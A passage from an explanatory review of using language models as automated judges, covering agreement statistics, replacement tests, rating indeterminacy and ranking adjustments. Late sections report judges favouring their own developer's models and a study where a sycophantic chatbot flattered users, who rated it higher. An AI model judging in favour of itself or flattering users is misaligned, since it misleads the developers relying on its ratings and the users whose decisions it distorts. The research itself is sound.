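| People's scores | *R* | *H* | *J* | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 1.73 | 2.67 | any | 0 |

The result is 2.67 / 4.44 = 0.60. GPT-4 scored 0.87 on why programmers had made their changes. The score is useful for comparing judges where people broadly agree, but it gives almost no information about disputed items, where a developer may most want help.

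### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

Knowing the human ceiling still leaves a decision about how close is close enough. The alternative annotator test, which Calderon and colleagues devised, gives a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items that they have all rated:

1. Leave one person out.
2. For each item, check whether the judge or the left-out person matches more of the remaining people.
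3. Calculate how often the judge does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the judge.
4. Test whether the judge's figure is higher than the person's after subtracting an allowance from the person's figure, because people cost more.
5. Repeat for each person, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

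Suppose that over 100 items the judge matches the others better on 12, the left-out person does better on 18, and they tie on 70. The judge does at least as well on 82% of items and the person on 88%. Calderon and colleagues suggest allowing the judge to fall short by up to 20 percentage points when the people are experts and 10 when they are crowd workers. With an allowance of 20 points, the judge wins clearly (p ≈ 0.006). With 10, it doesn't (p ≈ 0.23). A win means that the judge isn't much worse than the person, given the difference in cost. The larger allowance makes it easier to win against an expert, although an expert's mistakes may matter more.

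The researchers tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. At least one model passed with some prompt on every dataset except MT-Bench. Failing on MT-Bench isn't strong evidence against the judges, because most of its comparisons had verdicts from only two of the three experts, so leaving one expert out left a single verdict to match.

The test works best when the same people rate every item, which is rare with large crowds. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It picks three people's ratings of each item at random, replaces one with the judge's, and checks how much alpha falls. It repeats this on many random samples of the items, and the judge passes if the rise in disagreement is reliably below 10%. The test still can't be used on ordinary side-by-side votes, because it needs at least three ratings per item and each pair has a vote from only one user.

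Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, the judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). With each judge's best prompt, they passed in 95 (47%), but the best of several attempts will sometimes pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt.

One dataset of photographs also had correct labels, so the researchers could check the test against them. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a typical person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

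Passing the test means little when people barely agree with each other. Replacing one person with a judge that answers at random lowers the panel's alpha by about two-thirds, because only one of the three pairs of raters still consists of two people. If people's alpha is 0.30, it falls by 0.20, which is more than the 0.07 allowed, so the random judge fails. The random judge can pass if people's alpha is 0.05, because the fall is only about 0.03 and nearly 0.10 is allowed. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, random judges began to pass when human alpha fell below 0.1, and the researchers recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

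This rules out many datasets of people's preferences. Alpha was 0.28 for MultiPref, a set of preferences between chatbot answers, but only 0.12 for two sets of image preferences, 0.04 for videos and 0.01 for synthetic speech. People agreed so little about synthetic speech that a developer could replace one of them with almost any other source of ratings without making the ratings less consistent.

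### When more than one rating is defensible

All these measures assume that each rater has a single verdict. But the engineer with the two etiquette lists might think one is better for a formal meeting and the other for dinner, so either vote would be reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the rating form lets such raters choose only one option.

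When raters must choose one answer, a researcher can record a disagreement between people and an automated judge even though both treat the same answers as reasonable equally often. Suppose 30% of people think a comment is clearly toxic, 40% think it clearly isn't, and 30% think either answer is defensible. If the undecided people all answer "no", 70% say the comment isn't toxic. If a judge, asked many times, has the same split but answers "yes" in the undecided cases, it labels the comment toxic 60% of the time.

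If people must answer "yes" or "no" and 60% answer "yes", all of that 60% may be sure, or half of them may have thought "no" equally reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that no analysis of the answers can distinguish such cases unless the form has an option for every combination of reasonable answers. For a yes-or-no question, adding a "maybe" option is enough if the instructions tell people to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. An ordinary "tie" button is not a reliable substitute, because voters also use it for other reasons.

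The researchers recommend asking people and automated judges to mark every reasonable rating for an item. Whoever uses the judge can then decide how to treat the unclear cases. For example, a moderator might remove any comment that could reasonably be called toxic, while a researcher might count only the clear cases. In simulations, collecting one response per item on a form that let people mark any combination of ratings was as useful for choosing a judge as collecting three per item on a form that didn't.

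Across 11 rating tasks, researchers compared automated judges with people who were forced to pick a single rating for each item. Choosing the judge that agreed most with these forced answers sometimes meant choosing one that performed about 30% worse than the best available. For toxic comments, Claude Sonnet 3.5 agreed most with the forced answers and Mistral Small ranked second from last, but Mistral Small ranked first when the researchers allowed for several reasonable ratings.

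That reversal depends on an assumption about the people who rated the comments. Each had to choose a single answer, and "not toxic" and "hard to say" were combined into one category. Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often someone whose answer fell in that category would also have accepted "toxic". If the rate was 30%, decisions based on Mistral Small's ratings matched decisions based on people's ratings for 84% of comments, compared with 55% for Claude Sonnet 3.5. If the rate was zero, the figures were 6% for Mistral Small and 61% for Claude Sonnet 3.5. Asking people to mark every acceptable rating on even a small sample of comments would have shown which assumption was closer to the truth.

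## How closely automated judges match human ratings

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with one another. Later studies have found agreement ranging from almost perfect to almost none. The result depends on who the human raters are, what they are judging, and how much the answers differ in quality.

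### Experts and voters in 2023

MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, maths and role-play. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models and had 58 experts, mostly graduate students, compare them in pairs, which produced about 3,000 votes. They also took 3,000 votes by ordinary visitors to Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 judged the same pairs with the answers in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as draws.

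| Votes counted | GPT-4 and an expert | Two experts | GPT-4 and an Arena voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, including draws | 66% | 63% | 64% |
| Only those where both chose a winner | 85% | 81% | 87% |

The expert figures are for the first question in each conversation, and the figures for the follow-up question were similar. Only one person voted on each Arena pair, so the study couldn't measure how often Arena voters agree with each other.

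The second row overstates how well weak judges match human ratings. On the Arena votes, GPT-3.5 and an early Claude agreed with voters 83% and 84% of the time, not far behind GPT-4. But these figures cover only about half of the votes, compared with 63% for GPT-4, because the weaker judges changed their verdicts more often when the answers swapped places. With draws included, they agreed with voters 54% and 53% of the time.

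The models also varied widely in quality, from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no training as a chatbot, so many pairs had an obvious winner. Agreement between GPT-4 and the experts rose from about 70% for models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs. Comparing 85% with 81% is fair because the experts judged the same mix of pairs, but a developer comparing two good chatbots shouldn't expect 85% agreement.

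Some of the disagreements were close calls. When an expert's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the expert GPT-4's reasoning. The experts found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%, although a confident explanation may have swayed some of them.

### Voters and closely matched chatbots

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) repeated the Arena comparison with better chatbots and newer judges. Han and Kim took 4,000 votes from 2025 on nine strong chatbots, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and kept only votes that named a winner. Kappa between judge and voter ranged from 0.05 for GPT-6 Luna to 0.30 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with a median of 0.22.

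If voters chose the left and right answers equally often, these kappas mean that the judges matched the voter on roughly 54% to 70% of the pairs in which they picked a winner. GPT-4 matched voters on 87% in 2023. The new judges are much more capable than GPT-4, so the most likely reason for the drop is that the answers were closer in quality. Voters' choices between two good answers also depend more on personal taste, which no judge can predict from the text.

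In a study of spoken conversations, automated judges were also less accurate when the two conversations being compared were closer in quality. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of strangers who had talked for at least 25 minutes and then rated their own conversation. Small open-weight models judged which of two conversations had gone better. The best judge was right 94% of the time when one conversation was among the most successful and the other among the least. On more ordinary pairs, no judge was right more than 67% of the time, and always choosing the longer conversation was right 61% of the time.

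The researchers then tested the judges on calls in which people booked or changed a flight with a voice assistant or a human agent. Observers had compared the calls on whether the agent completed the task, and one observer agreed with the others 84% of the time. The judges agreed with the observers between 38% and 65% of the time, and always choosing the shorter call also gave 65% agreement.

### Specialists

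Specialists may notice errors that ordinary voters and automated judges miss. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues had ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compare two models' answers to 25 requests in their own field. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%. Telling it to act as an expert in the field raised these figures to 68% and 64%. The dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%.

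The researchers also recruited ten lay people per field. GPT-4 agreed with them 80% of the time, but only 76% when it acted as an expert. One explanation is that developers train models largely on lay people's preferences. The specialists also objected to problems that GPT-4 didn't mention in its explanations, such as an answer suggesting a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms.

The differences may come from very few questions. All eight of GPT-4's figures are multiples of 4%, or one question in 25, so the instruction to act as an expert may have changed the result on a single question in each field.

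Later studies suggest that the task matters at least as much as the rater's profession. Automated judges do best on narrow questions with a definite answer. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), GPT-5.1 checked points such as whether a model had repeated a clinician's suggestion. Measured against a clinician's own reading, GPT-5.1 was correct in at least 95% of the cases it flagged and caught at least 96% of the cases it should have flagged.

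Written criteria also help automated judges match human ratings, because someone has already decided what to check for. In *PRBench* (2025), automated judges and pairs of experts marked whether answers to 101 professional tasks met each item on a list of criteria. The best judges agreed with the experts as well as the experts agreed with each other. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found high agreement on medical documentation and much lower agreement on diagnosis and safety, where physicians also disagree.

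| Task | Judge and experts | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Medical documentation and extracting facts | 0.82–0.93 | – |
| Professional answers, item by item | kappa 0.60 | kappa 0.59 |
| Diagnosis and safety | 0.47–0.71 | 0.57–0.73 |
| Better answer overall, dietetics | 64–68% | 75% |
| Better answer overall, mental health | 60–64% | 72% |

The rows use different measures, so only comparisons within a row are safe.

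An automated judge that matches human ratings on one criterion may not match them on another. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) had three people and GPT-5.4 score a university chatbot's answers to 43 questions on a scale from 0 to 2. GPT-5.4's average score was within 0.04 of the people's for whether the university's documents supported the answer, but 0.20 higher for whether the answer was correct. The people also agreed with one another less about correctness (an alpha of 0.69) than about document support (0.89). *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Williams and colleagues in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria.

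How closely an automated judge matches expert ratings can depend as much on the experts as on the judge. Across 13 studies collected in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), agreement with experts ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians who labelled the same 50 answers had a kappa of only 0.47, and all four automated judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician.

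### Health questions in India

Some of the lowest agreement comes from a study of health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write 810 questions of the kind they would ask a doctor or nurse, such as whether papaya leaves help against dengue or how to control diabetes without tablets. Three models answered, and 23 paid native speakers rated each answer "yes", "somewhat" or "no" on clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. About half of these raters had also written questions.

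Two automated judges, GPT-4o and the Indian model Sarvam-M, rated the same answers as people did. The judges' scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with people's. Agreement with people was weakest on helpfulness, where the correlation was 0.09 for GPT-4o and 0.02 for Sarvam-M. Helpfulness is also the criterion that depends most on the asker's circumstances, such as which clinics are nearby and what the family believes.

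The correlation was low partly because the judges gave nearly every answer close to full marks. Relative to their averages, people's scores varied about four times as much as the judges'. Scores that hardly distinguish between answers can't correlate strongly with anyone's ratings. Individual people's ratings are also noisy, which would lower the correlation even for a good judge.

### Small judges on an ordinary computer

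In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, and their scores correlated with one another at 0.97, which is unusually high. Scores from two small models that can run on an ordinary computer, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, correlated with the people's average at only 0.28 and 0.34, and were 23 and 10 points too high on average. Because the people agreed so closely, noise in their ratings can't explain these results.

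Agreement depended heavily on the task:

| Task | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Following instructions | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Mathematics | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Reasoning | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Writing | 0.16 | 0.13 |

With only 60 answers per task, small differences mean little. GPT-2, a tiny model from 2019, wrote all the answers, so many were probably bad in ways people could easily see. The result is a reason to be cautious about small judges, but it doesn't show how they would rate a modern chatbot's answers.

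### How errors cancel in a ranking

A judge with many wrong verdicts can still rank chatbots correctly. Suppose people prefer chatbot A to chatbot B in a share *p* of pairs, and the judge reverses their verdict at random in a share *e* of pairs. The judge then prefers A in

*p* × (1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*) × *e* = 50% + (1 − 2*e*) × (*p* − 50%)

If people prefer chatbot A's answer to chatbot B's in 60% of pairs, and an automated judge reverses a random 30% of their verdicts, the judge will pick A in about 54%. Random errors shrink A's lead, but on average they don't reverse it unless the judge is wrong more than half the time. A smaller lead takes more pairs to detect. With 100 pairs, B would come out ahead by chance about one time in five, but with 2,500, almost never.

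Bias has a different effect because it pushes every verdict in the same direction. Suppose the judge is also biased toward B's style, enough to switch ten percent of all its verdicts from A to B.

| People prefer A in | Judge with random errors | Judge with random errors and a bias towards B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of pairs | 54% | 44% |
| 80% of pairs | 62% | 52% |

The judge's bias puts the chatbots in the wrong order in the close contest, and judging more pairs only makes that order look more certain. The same bias doesn't change the order in the one-sided contest. This difference may partly explain why the best judge in *GAUGE* ordered clearly unequal customer-service agents almost perfectly but got 31% of the close pairs wrong.

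A bias that raises every chatbot's scores equally doesn't change their ranking. The average scores from the generous automated judges in India put the three models in broadly the same order as people's scores did. But in direct comparisons, people preferred Qwen3 to Sarvam-M, while GPT-4o's judgments favored Sarvam-M. Sarvam-M's judgments of its own answers against Qwen3's favored Qwen3, as people's did.

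### Substitutes for the Arena ranking

In 2024, developers who couldn't wait for thousands of human votes often used AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard to predict a model's place on Arena. In both tests, every model answers the same set of requests, a judge compares its answers with those of one baseline model, and the models are ranked by how often they win. *Auto-Arena* (2024) compared automated rankings of nine models with Arena's. The rank correlation was 0.82 for a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for answer length, 0.83 for MT-Bench and 0.86 for Arena-Hard. Arena-Hard's developers had reported a closer match of 98.6%, the figure that Singh and colleagues cite.

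*On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) tested 23 models and found that the automated tests correlated less strongly with Arena than their developers had reported at release, especially AlpacaEval. Arena-Hard's correlation was still above 0.9.

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) reports a much weaker match for 22 models. When a judge compared every model with the same opponent, the average Kendall's tau between the resulting ranking and Arena's was 0.48. Tau is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, so a tau of 0.48 means that about a quarter of the pairs were in opposite orders. Tau is usually lower than the rank correlations above for the same two rankings, so the gap between this result and the earlier ones is smaller than it looks.

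The rankings based on a single opponent had an average tau of 0.90 with the ranking the judge produced by comparing every pair, so using a single opponent wasn't the main reason for the gap with Arena's ranking. The rest of the gap could come from the judge's preferences or from the requests, since Arena's voters had written their own.

### Rankings of close rivals

Han and Kim ruled out the second possibility by giving judges the same requests and answers that people had voted on, as *DSArena* (2026) did with 500 votes on data-science reports. Before collecting the verdicts, Han and Kim predicted a median tau above 0.8 across judges, but the result was 0.67.

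| Judge | Tau with voters' ranking | Pairs in the wrong order, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 15 |

Voters had a clear favourite in 23 pairs of models. The two best judges, Haiku and Flash-Lite, each reliably identified it in 22 of them with only 25 verdicts per pair. Reliably identifying the favourite from human votes took a sample of 50 or more in eight of the 23 pairs. With the verdicts available, the other judges failed to settle on the voters' favourite more often, Sonnet in six pairs, Opus in eight and Luna in 16.

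These failures look more like bias than random error. Opus scored models from Anthropic, its own developer, ten percentage points higher than voters did, and Sonnet, also from Anthropic, scored them seven points higher. Both ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while voters ranked it seventh. Luna, an OpenAI model, scored Anthropic's models about 25 points higher than voters did, but it ran with its reasoning turned off, which may have made it a worse judge. The larger Anthropic models may have matched voters less well than Haiku because they give more weight to correctness than casual voters do, but the study didn't test this.

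Specialists' rankings can be even harder to reproduce. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 American physicians compared answers to questions in their own specialties that other physicians had asked in practice. The answers came from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence, a specialised medical tool whose developer sent out the survey. The physicians preferred OpenEvidence on accuracy, usefulness, sources, ease of checking and completeness.

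The three general models then judged the same pairs. They mostly agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, but they ordered the others differently. Average tau across the five criteria was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5 ordered more than half of the pairs of systems differently from the physicians. Some of these reversals matter little, because the physicians rated Claude and Gemini about equal on accuracy. But the physicians ranked GPT-5.5 last on every criterion, while GPT-5.5 rated its own answers highly.

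Agreement can also vary widely by subject. In *Before the Action* (2026), experts and an automated judge each ranked 16 models on how well they proposed hypotheses. The rank correlation (tau) between the two was 0.97 in financial analysis but 0.53 in biomedical science, where the judge ranked one model nine places lower than the experts did. The top three models in biomedical science were still the same in both rankings.

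The evidence therefore supports using a good automated judge to check specific points against a text or a list of criteria, and to separate strong chatbots from weak ones. There is much less support for using one to rank chatbots of similar quality or to replace specialists in rating overall quality, unless the developer has first compared the judge's ratings with those of the relevant people on that task.

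### When judges agree with one another

Developers without human ratings sometimes check a judge against a second judge. But judges usually agree with each other more than with people. That was true of the judges in India and of Tiwari's two small judges, whose ratings correlated at 0.53 with each other. Even in 2023, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 agreed on 94% of the Arena pairs in which both chose a winner, more than either agreed with voters.

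Models learn from similar text and preference data, so they can share preferences that people don't have. They are also missing the same information about the user. Two judges that favour detailed answers will both rate a long reply highly, even if the user wanted a short one.

In *Self-Preference of AI Judges*, Arena (2026) had twelve models re-judge 1,460 of its votes and reports that judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. When all twelve models chose the same answer, the voter had chosen it only 60.6% of the time, according to Han and Kim's account of the study. Some of that disagreement must come from the voters, since a second person might also have disagreed with the first.

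Han and Kim faced the same difficulty. Three judges from different companies all disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of the pairs where each picked a winner. If their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5%. Either a bias shared by the judges or unusual choices by voters would produce this excess. Unusual choices probably explain much of it, because when Han and Kim averaged over many votes, all three judges were wrong about which model people preferred for only one pair of models.

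A second judge can still reveal that the first is unreliable. Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 of the 23 pairs of models, and seven of those conclusions were right. When the researchers also required Haiku to agree, seven of the eight remaining conclusions were right, but 15 pairs had no clear conclusion. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs and made the same single mistake, so checking one against the other didn't change any conclusions. A developer therefore can't tell from agreement alone whether two judges are both right or share an error.

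Adding more judges doesn't solve this. A majority vote of Han and Kim's five judges ranked the models less accurately than Haiku or Flash-Lite alone, and Feng and colleagues' panel of models had an average tau of −0.07 with physicians. In *LLMAdBench*, a vote among eight judges predicted people's preferences less well than Qwen3-8B, a single small model trained on human ratings.

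## Presentation, flattery and correctness as sources of disagreement

Automated judges and users can each share preferences that the other group lacks. A researcher can look for these by comparing how often each group chooses answers with a particular feature. To test whether charts matter, for example, the researcher takes every pair in which one answer has more charts, then counts how often each group chose that answer.

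If people usually choose the answer with more charts, that alone is weak evidence that they prefer charts, because better chatbots may simply draw more of them. But this would also lead the judge to choose answers with more charts, since it rates the same pairs. If people chose the answer with more charts in 70% of pairs and the judge did so in 57%, charts probably matter more to people than to the judge, or charts tend to accompany some other quality that people value more.

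### Charts, tool calls and statistical checks

*DSArena* made this comparison for nine features. On its site, users upload a dataset and ask for an analysis, for instance of house prices. The user picks one AI model, the site adds a second, and each model writes a report with figures, tables and conclusions. The user votes for one report without knowing which model wrote it, and can't call a draw. In four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models. Claude Opus 5 came first, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

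In 1,751 votes, users ticked reasons for their choice. They ticked "more complete" in 60.9% of these votes, "more accurate" in 48.5% and "better charts" in 31.8%. Opus 5 did best when users ticked completeness or charts, and GPT-5.6 Sol did best when they ticked accuracy. The accuracy ticks reflect only users' impressions, because nobody checked the analyses independently.

Three automated judges then chose between the reports in 500 of the pairs. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with the user's vote 66.2% of the time, MiMo V2.6 Pro 66.6% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 67.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The table shows how often people and judges chose the report with more of each feature, or with the shorter running time.

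| Feature of the chosen report | People | Average of three judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| More figures | 69.7% | 56.7% | +13.0 points |
| More pages | 68.9% | 57.6% | +11.3 points |
| Shorter running time | 37.4% | 31.1% | +6.3 points |
| More files produced | 64.9% | 71.7% | −6.8 points |
| More tool calls | 60.6% | 67.9% | −7.3 points |

People and model judges hardly differed in their preferences for word count or number of tables, so people weren't just choosing the bigger report. In their written explanations, the model judges stressed validation, consistent numbers and statistical support for the conclusions. The researchers suggest that users want to find the main results quickly, and that charts help.

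Both people and model judges usually chose the analysis that took longer. But the votes leave out users who lost patience and cancelled. Of the cancellations of a slow analysis made after the other report had arrived, 80.6% happened within ten minutes.

The differences for figures and pages are less certain than they look. Across all 2,038 votes, people chose the report with more figures only 57.2% of the time and the one with more pages 50.4% of the time. These rates are close to or below the judges' rates in the table. A random sample of 500 votes would rarely differ this much from the full set, so the researchers may not have drawn the sample at random, or they may have counted the features differently. The comparison within the sample is still fair because people and judges saw the same reports, but it may not hold for the site's users in general.

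### When charts and correctness conflict

In 37 of the 500 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. People chose the more correct report in 15 of these pairs (40.5%), Sonnet in 25 (67.6%), and Luna and MiMo in 29 each (78.4%).

One disagreement was about a survival analysis, which estimates how long an event such as death or equipment failure takes to happen. The user preferred the report by Claude Opus 4.6, which had better charts. All three judges preferred the one by GPT-5.6 Terra. Two gave the reasons that it dealt properly with cases in which the event hadn't happened yet, and that it didn't treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that two groups were the same.

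These are good reasons, but the 37 pairs can't show that the judges were right, because the judges decided which report was more correct. If their views on correctness were no better than guesses, they would still tend to choose the reports they had called more correct, while people would choose those reports only about half the time. A statistician would have to check the reports without knowing how anyone had voted.

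The number of pairs is also small, so people's 40.5% is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 57%. It doesn't show that people preferred less correct reports. They may have paid little attention to correctness, been unable to judge it, or disagreed with the judges about it.

The judges also ranked the 12 models differently from people. The rank correlation with the ranking from people's votes on the same pairs was 0.64 for Sonnet, 0.54 for MiMo and 0.46 for Luna, which was one of the 12 models. Some of this difference must be due to chance. With 500 pairs, each model appears only about 83 times, and six models in the middle of the full ranking lie within about 80 points of one another. A second sample of 500 human votes would probably have put some of them in a different order. The researchers could have measured this chance variation by comparing rankings from two separate samples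 of human votes.

### Adjusting a ranking for length and formatting

If raters favour long answers, a chatbot can rise in a ranking by writing more. Researchers can estimate this effect and remove it by adding length to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a − w × x))

As before, *a* and *b* are the chatbots' strengths. In the new term, *x* is the length of A's answer minus the length of B's, and *w* is the effect of length on the vote. If *w* is zero, the formula is the ordinary one. To adjust for several features, a researcher replaces *w* × *x* with a sum, *w*₁ × *x*₁ + *w*₂ × *x*₂ and so on. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) adjusts for answer length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists.

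The fitting procedure estimates the strengths and the weights together, and it can separate them because the difference in length between two chatbots' answers varies between requests. If A wins mainly when its answer is much longer, the procedure attributes those wins to length and lowers A's strength. If A wins just as often when the answers are equally long, *w* stays near zero. But if A's answers were always longer by the same amount, the votes couldn't show whether A won through length or quality.

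*DSArena* adjusts for all nine of its features at once and for any preference for the report in the first position. It measures each feature on a logarithmic scale, so going from 4 figures to 9 counts as much as going from 9 to 19. It then divides the differences by their standard deviation, a measure of how much they typically vary. It reports each weight *w* as an odds ratio, e^*w*, the factor by which an advantage of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of winning.

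| Report with more | Share of votes won | Odds ratio after adjustment | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures | 57.2% | 1.68 | 1.36–2.14 |
| Running time | 69.3% | 1.59 | 1.29–1.99 |
| Tables | 68.7% | 1.58 | 1.34–1.91 |
| Words | 68.3% | 0.81 | 0.52–1.26 |
| Pages | 50.4% | 0.73 | 0.45–1.14 |

An odds ratio of 1.68 means that if two models are equally strong, the one whose report is one standard deviation ahead on figures should win 63% of the votes. Without the adjustment, a model that always had this advantage would appear to lead by about 90 points.

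The table also shows why the choice of features matters. Reports with more words won 68.3% of votes, but word count had no clear effect once the formula included the other features. A researcher who adjusted a ranking for word count alone would therefore have attributed to length wins that had more to do with tables, figures or running time.

Adjusting a ranking for presentation may remove real quality along with decoration, because a chart can make a result easier to understand and a longer analysis can include checks that a shorter one leaves out. The adjusted ranking therefore isn't necessarily fairer. It estimates how the models would compare if their reports looked alike, so the unadjusted ranking is more useful to a developer who wants to know which model users like best.

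The odds ratios also don't prove that adding charts would win votes, because a report with more charts may be better in ways that none of the nine features measures. To find out, a researcher would have to add or remove charts without changing the analysis.

### Repeated text and self-preference

Remeli and Hardt ran a similar experiment on automated judges, using repeated text instead of charts. Some models keep writing after their final answer, repeating it or the question. The researchers took 500 pairs of answers to reasoning questions and added three copies of the question and answer to one answer in each pair. The judge was o3, an OpenAI model from 2025.

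Without the added repetition, the judge chose the first answer 65% of the time. That fell to 29% when the first answer contained the repetition and rose to 81% when the second one did. The repetition affected the judge's choices when both answers were right or both were wrong, but when only one was right, any effect was small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers had asked the judge which answer it was more confident was correct, and repeating an answer doesn't make it wrong. In that sense the judge's penalty for repetition was a mistake, but it improved the ranking because models that repeated themselves also tended to be less accurate. A developer could therefore raise a model's ranking by fixing its repetition without improving its reasoning.

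The experiment was part of a larger test of whether side-by-side comparisons reward correct answers or merely attractive ones. Remeli and Hardt took five sets of questions with known answers and had judges compare models' answers without seeing the solutions. They checked the judges' rankings against the models' accuracy. On four of the five sets, the small model gpt-oss-20b, acting as a judge, put only 6–9% of model pairs in the wrong order, even though both answers were right or both were wrong in almost 58% of its comparisons.

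The fifth set consisted of factual questions so hard that gpt-oss-20b could answer only 4.9% of them itself. It still put 80% of model pairs in the right order when it compared answers, but only about 62% when it had to mark each answer right or wrong. A judge can apparently notice which of two answers looks more reliable without knowing the correct one. The test excluded models with nearly equal accuracy, which made ranking somewhat easier, and questions with definite answers may suit judges better than requests for advice.

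Adjusting for length and formatting hardly changed these rankings. Adjusting for self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour models from its own family, also made little difference, but this result is weaker evidence. With a single judge, a model belongs to the judge's family in all of its comparisons or in none, so the effect of favouritism on the votes is indistinguishable from the effect of the model's strength. The same is true of length when one chatbot's answers are always longer by the same amount.

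Measuring self-preference requires a second source of ratings, such as people or a judge from another company. Han and Kim used human votes and found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored Anthropic's models higher than voters did. But part of the difference might come from a quality that the judge detects and voters overlook.

### Confident mistakes

People also respond to features that don't make an answer correct, such as a confident tone. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) studied this using summaries of news articles, product descriptions and how-to guides written by models of that period. One group of paid crowdworkers rated each answer's overall quality from 1 to 5, and another marked ten kinds of error. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

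The researchers then gave the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious. They checked 300 of the answers themselves and compared their findings with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but more in the assertive answers and fewer in the cautious ones. Across all the answers, assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68.

The instructions changed what the models wrote as well as how they wrote it. When asked for a sloe gin recipe, for example, a cautious model replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and described ordinary gin instead. Models told to be cautious refused 24% of requests, up from 3.5%, and the researchers left these refusals out of the main comparison. The remaining cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers found fewer factual errors in them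 than in ordinary answers, but the crowdworkers thought they contained more. This is the clearest sign that tone influenced the crowdworkers, although the researchers who checked the answers knew what result they hoped to find.

A bad first impression seems to have had a similar effect. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some answers that belonged to a different request. The crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also as less factual, even though they had instructions to judge facts separately from the request. People may therefore not judge accuracy independently, even when it has its own question.

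The models in this study are now obsolete, but people still read answers in much the same way. More recently, good charts may have influenced votes on data-analysis reports the way a confident tone did in the study.

### How people rate flattery

Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, means agreeing with, praising or excusing a user more than the facts justify. It is a particular problem for user ratings because the rater is the person being flattered. The engineer preparing for Osaka might enjoy hearing that a plan to greet everyone with a firm handshake is perfect, and learn only at the meeting that it isn't.

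Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. In one experiment, 800 people in the United States each talked to a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. The researchers had instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and another to treat it as unreasonable. People rated the approving version's answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They were also more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship with the other person.

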